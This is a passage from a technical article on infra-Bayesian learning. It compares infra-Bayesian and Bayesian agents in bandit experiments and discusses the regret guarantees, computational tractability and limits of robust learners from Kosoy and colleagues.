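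Worst-case reasoning contributes little to this result. The program doesn't need unlimited rewards, because its model takes the policy as an input. The agent also knows everything about the problem, so it has no worst case to guard against, and its lower expectation is just the expected reward. Any agent that ranked whole policies with the same formula would do equally well, including one that followed functional decision theory.

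A second experiment does involve Knightian uncertainty. In each round, an unknown process sets the chance that each of two arms gives a reward of 1, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret could be as high as 0.3 per round, if the first arm's chance is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. An agent that always pulls the first arm could have a regret of 0.5 per round.

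The classical agents in this comparison started out certain of one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that other priors are possible, and that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also pull the second arm. The experiment therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on the prior, which the intervals don't determine, but it doesn't show that a sensible Bayesian does worse.

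In the third experiment, the trap bandit, the agents have to learn which of two arms gives a reward more often. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent starts with equal probabilities for the two arrangements of the arms but doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents start with a probability for that too.

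| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The numbers fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. The trapped arm is then worse than the other arm by an average of 9.6 per pull. In the median run in a risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior seems to have kept pulling it until the first catastrophe, which comes within 100 pulls with probability 0.63. Thompson sampling hardly helped, with a median regret of 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent took the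 worse arm in about 99 rounds out of 100 and lost 0.4 each time.

The losing Bayesian had an extreme prior. With the same numbers, the better-paying arm is a bad bet once the chance of a risky world exceeds 4%, so a Bayesian that put this chance at 5% would have started cautiously. Every agent's hypotheses also included the true world, but the losing Bayesian gave it too little weight. The experiment therefore tests robustness to a bad prior. It does not test the case that matters most for embedded agents, where no hypothesis is exactly right.

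Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds are still linear, so regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the bandit with intervals, this is deliberate. Even if the first arm pays at 0.7 for a million rounds, the agent won't switch, because an adversary might have been waiting for it to do so.

### What a learner can guarantee

Better guarantees exist for agents that start with many vague hypotheses and learn which of them hold. Kosoy studies a bandit in which each arm has its own set of possible outcome distributions. The learner has a list of hypotheses about which set belongs to which arm. In each round, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's true set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The adversary's choice can depend on the whole history.

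In this setting, regret compares the learner's total reward with what the best arm would guarantee to somebody who knew the true sets but not what the adversary would pick from them. This is a weaker standard than comparing the learner with the best arm in hindsight.

In Kosoy's example, the learner sets the traffic lights in a small city. People in one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The total number of trips has a fixed average that the learner doesn't know, but the split between the two destinations may change for any reason, including the lights. The learner can find out the average total, and it plans for the worst possible split. Over N days, its regret grows roughly as √N.

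Kosoy's algorithm combines optimism with pessimism. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm. If the arm yields at least that reward, the learner incurs no regret. If it doesn't, the outcomes contradict some hypotheses, and the learner discards them.

The proof needs four assumptions:

- A hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm.
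- The restrictions are equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal 0.7", and not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and can't change too fast as the outcome changes.
- A limited number of unknown parameters describe the hypotheses and enter the equations linearly.

The second assumption is the most restrictive in practice because it excludes inequalities, which are a natural way to state guarantees such as "this arm pays at least 0.4 on average". Kosoy reports that simple problems with hypotheses of this kind often have poor regret bounds.

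Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to reinforcement learning in episodes, with a finite number of states. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, they prove a regret bound of about

H · √(S³AT)

The best earlier bound was about H² · (SAT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 5 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and a million episodes, the new bound is about 220,000 and the old one about 680,000. The environment may respond to the whole history, as long as its responses stay within the sets of at least one of the learner's hypotheses.

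In this framework, the learner chooses a whole policy in each episode, and a hypothesis gives a set of possible outcomes for each policy. A hypothesis can therefore describe a predictor that reads the policy. In the Newcomb bandit, the options would be values of p, and one hypothesis would be that the box is full with probability p. A learner with low regret would then learn to one-box nearly always. It succeeds because it compares whole policies, as the methods of performative reinforcement learning do. The sets of outcomes help with a different problem, that the learner may not know exactly how others will respond.

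Appel and Kosoy's algorithm may take far too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first efficient learner for bandits of this type. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds T. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on √T growth. The result applies only when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations, and the reward is a linear function of the arm plus a linear function of the outcome. The reward condition alone excludes the traffic lights.

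These equations must also cut through the ball of outcomes at a clear angle instead of grazing its edge. For example, a horizontal line 0.999 above the centre of a circle of radius 1 meets the circle at two points, each 0.045 to the side of the centre. At a height of 1, the line touches the circle only at the top. An error of 0.001 in the learner's estimate of the line's height can therefore move the worst possible outcome by 45 times as much.

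Kosoy and Pathak show that small changes to these conditions make the problem NP-hard. Even when the true hypothesis is known, finding the best arm is hard if the outcomes are probabilities over a finite list of results instead of points in a ball, or if the arms form a general shape with flat faces. They also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. With a finite number of arms, they note, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits already achieves √T regret in polynomial time. An agent choosing among only a few policies in Newcomb's problem therefore does not need the new theory.

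### How much is the guarantee worth?

A learner with ordinary hypotheses may have no performance guarantee when all of them are false. Suppose action X always has a loss of 0 and action Y always has a loss of 1, and the learner's hypotheses all imply that its observations are independent random draws. One policy is to take Y as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then take X forever once they stop alternating. If the observations are tosses of a fair coin, this policy has an expected total loss of 2, so by the usual standard it has learned well. But if the observations always alternate, it takes Y forever and has a loss of 1 at every step.

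An infra-Bayesian learner can include the hypothesis that the observations could be anything. Action X guarantees zero loss under that hypothesis, so a learner with low regret has to take X nearly all the time in every world. This improves on the classical guarantee and requires no model of where the observations come from.

Critics have pointed out that the new guarantee is still weak because it concerns only the total reward. Suppose the best true hypothesis guarantees 0.4 per round, and luck that none of the agent's hypotheses explain raises the available reward to 0.7. The agent could waste 0.3 in every round, for instance by touching a stove that it knows to be hot, without having any regret. Supporters reply that natural algorithms wouldn't do this. An algorithm like Kosoy's always follows the best policy of some plausible hypothesis, so it touches the stove only if touching it is useful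 according to one of them. They add that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses can never be sure that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, so it has to keep exploring. But this defends only particular algorithms, and the regret bound still allows the waste.

A stricter standard is also hard to find. Requiring the learner to end up with a policy that is optimal under every true hypothesis may be asking for the impossible, because a vague hypothesis and a more detailed one can both be true and have no optimal policy in common.

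The most common complaint, that the theory is too pessimistic, applies to an agent with a single, all-inclusive hypothesis. Such an agent takes every possible world seriously and so acts as if it lived in the worst one, as Aryal and colleagues' agent does in the bandit with intervals. But Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with several hypotheses, and low regret on all of them, earns at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If a low-regret learner in that bandit also had the hypothesis that the first arm pays 0.7 on average, and this were true, it would come to earn about 0.7 per round.

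This answer works only if the agent has enough time and can recover from its mistakes. In the trap bandit, the only way for the agent to learn that a world is safe is to pull the arm that may be trapped. Even in a risky world, 100 pulls of that arm would pass without a catastrophe 37% of the time, and each pull would lose 9.6 on average.
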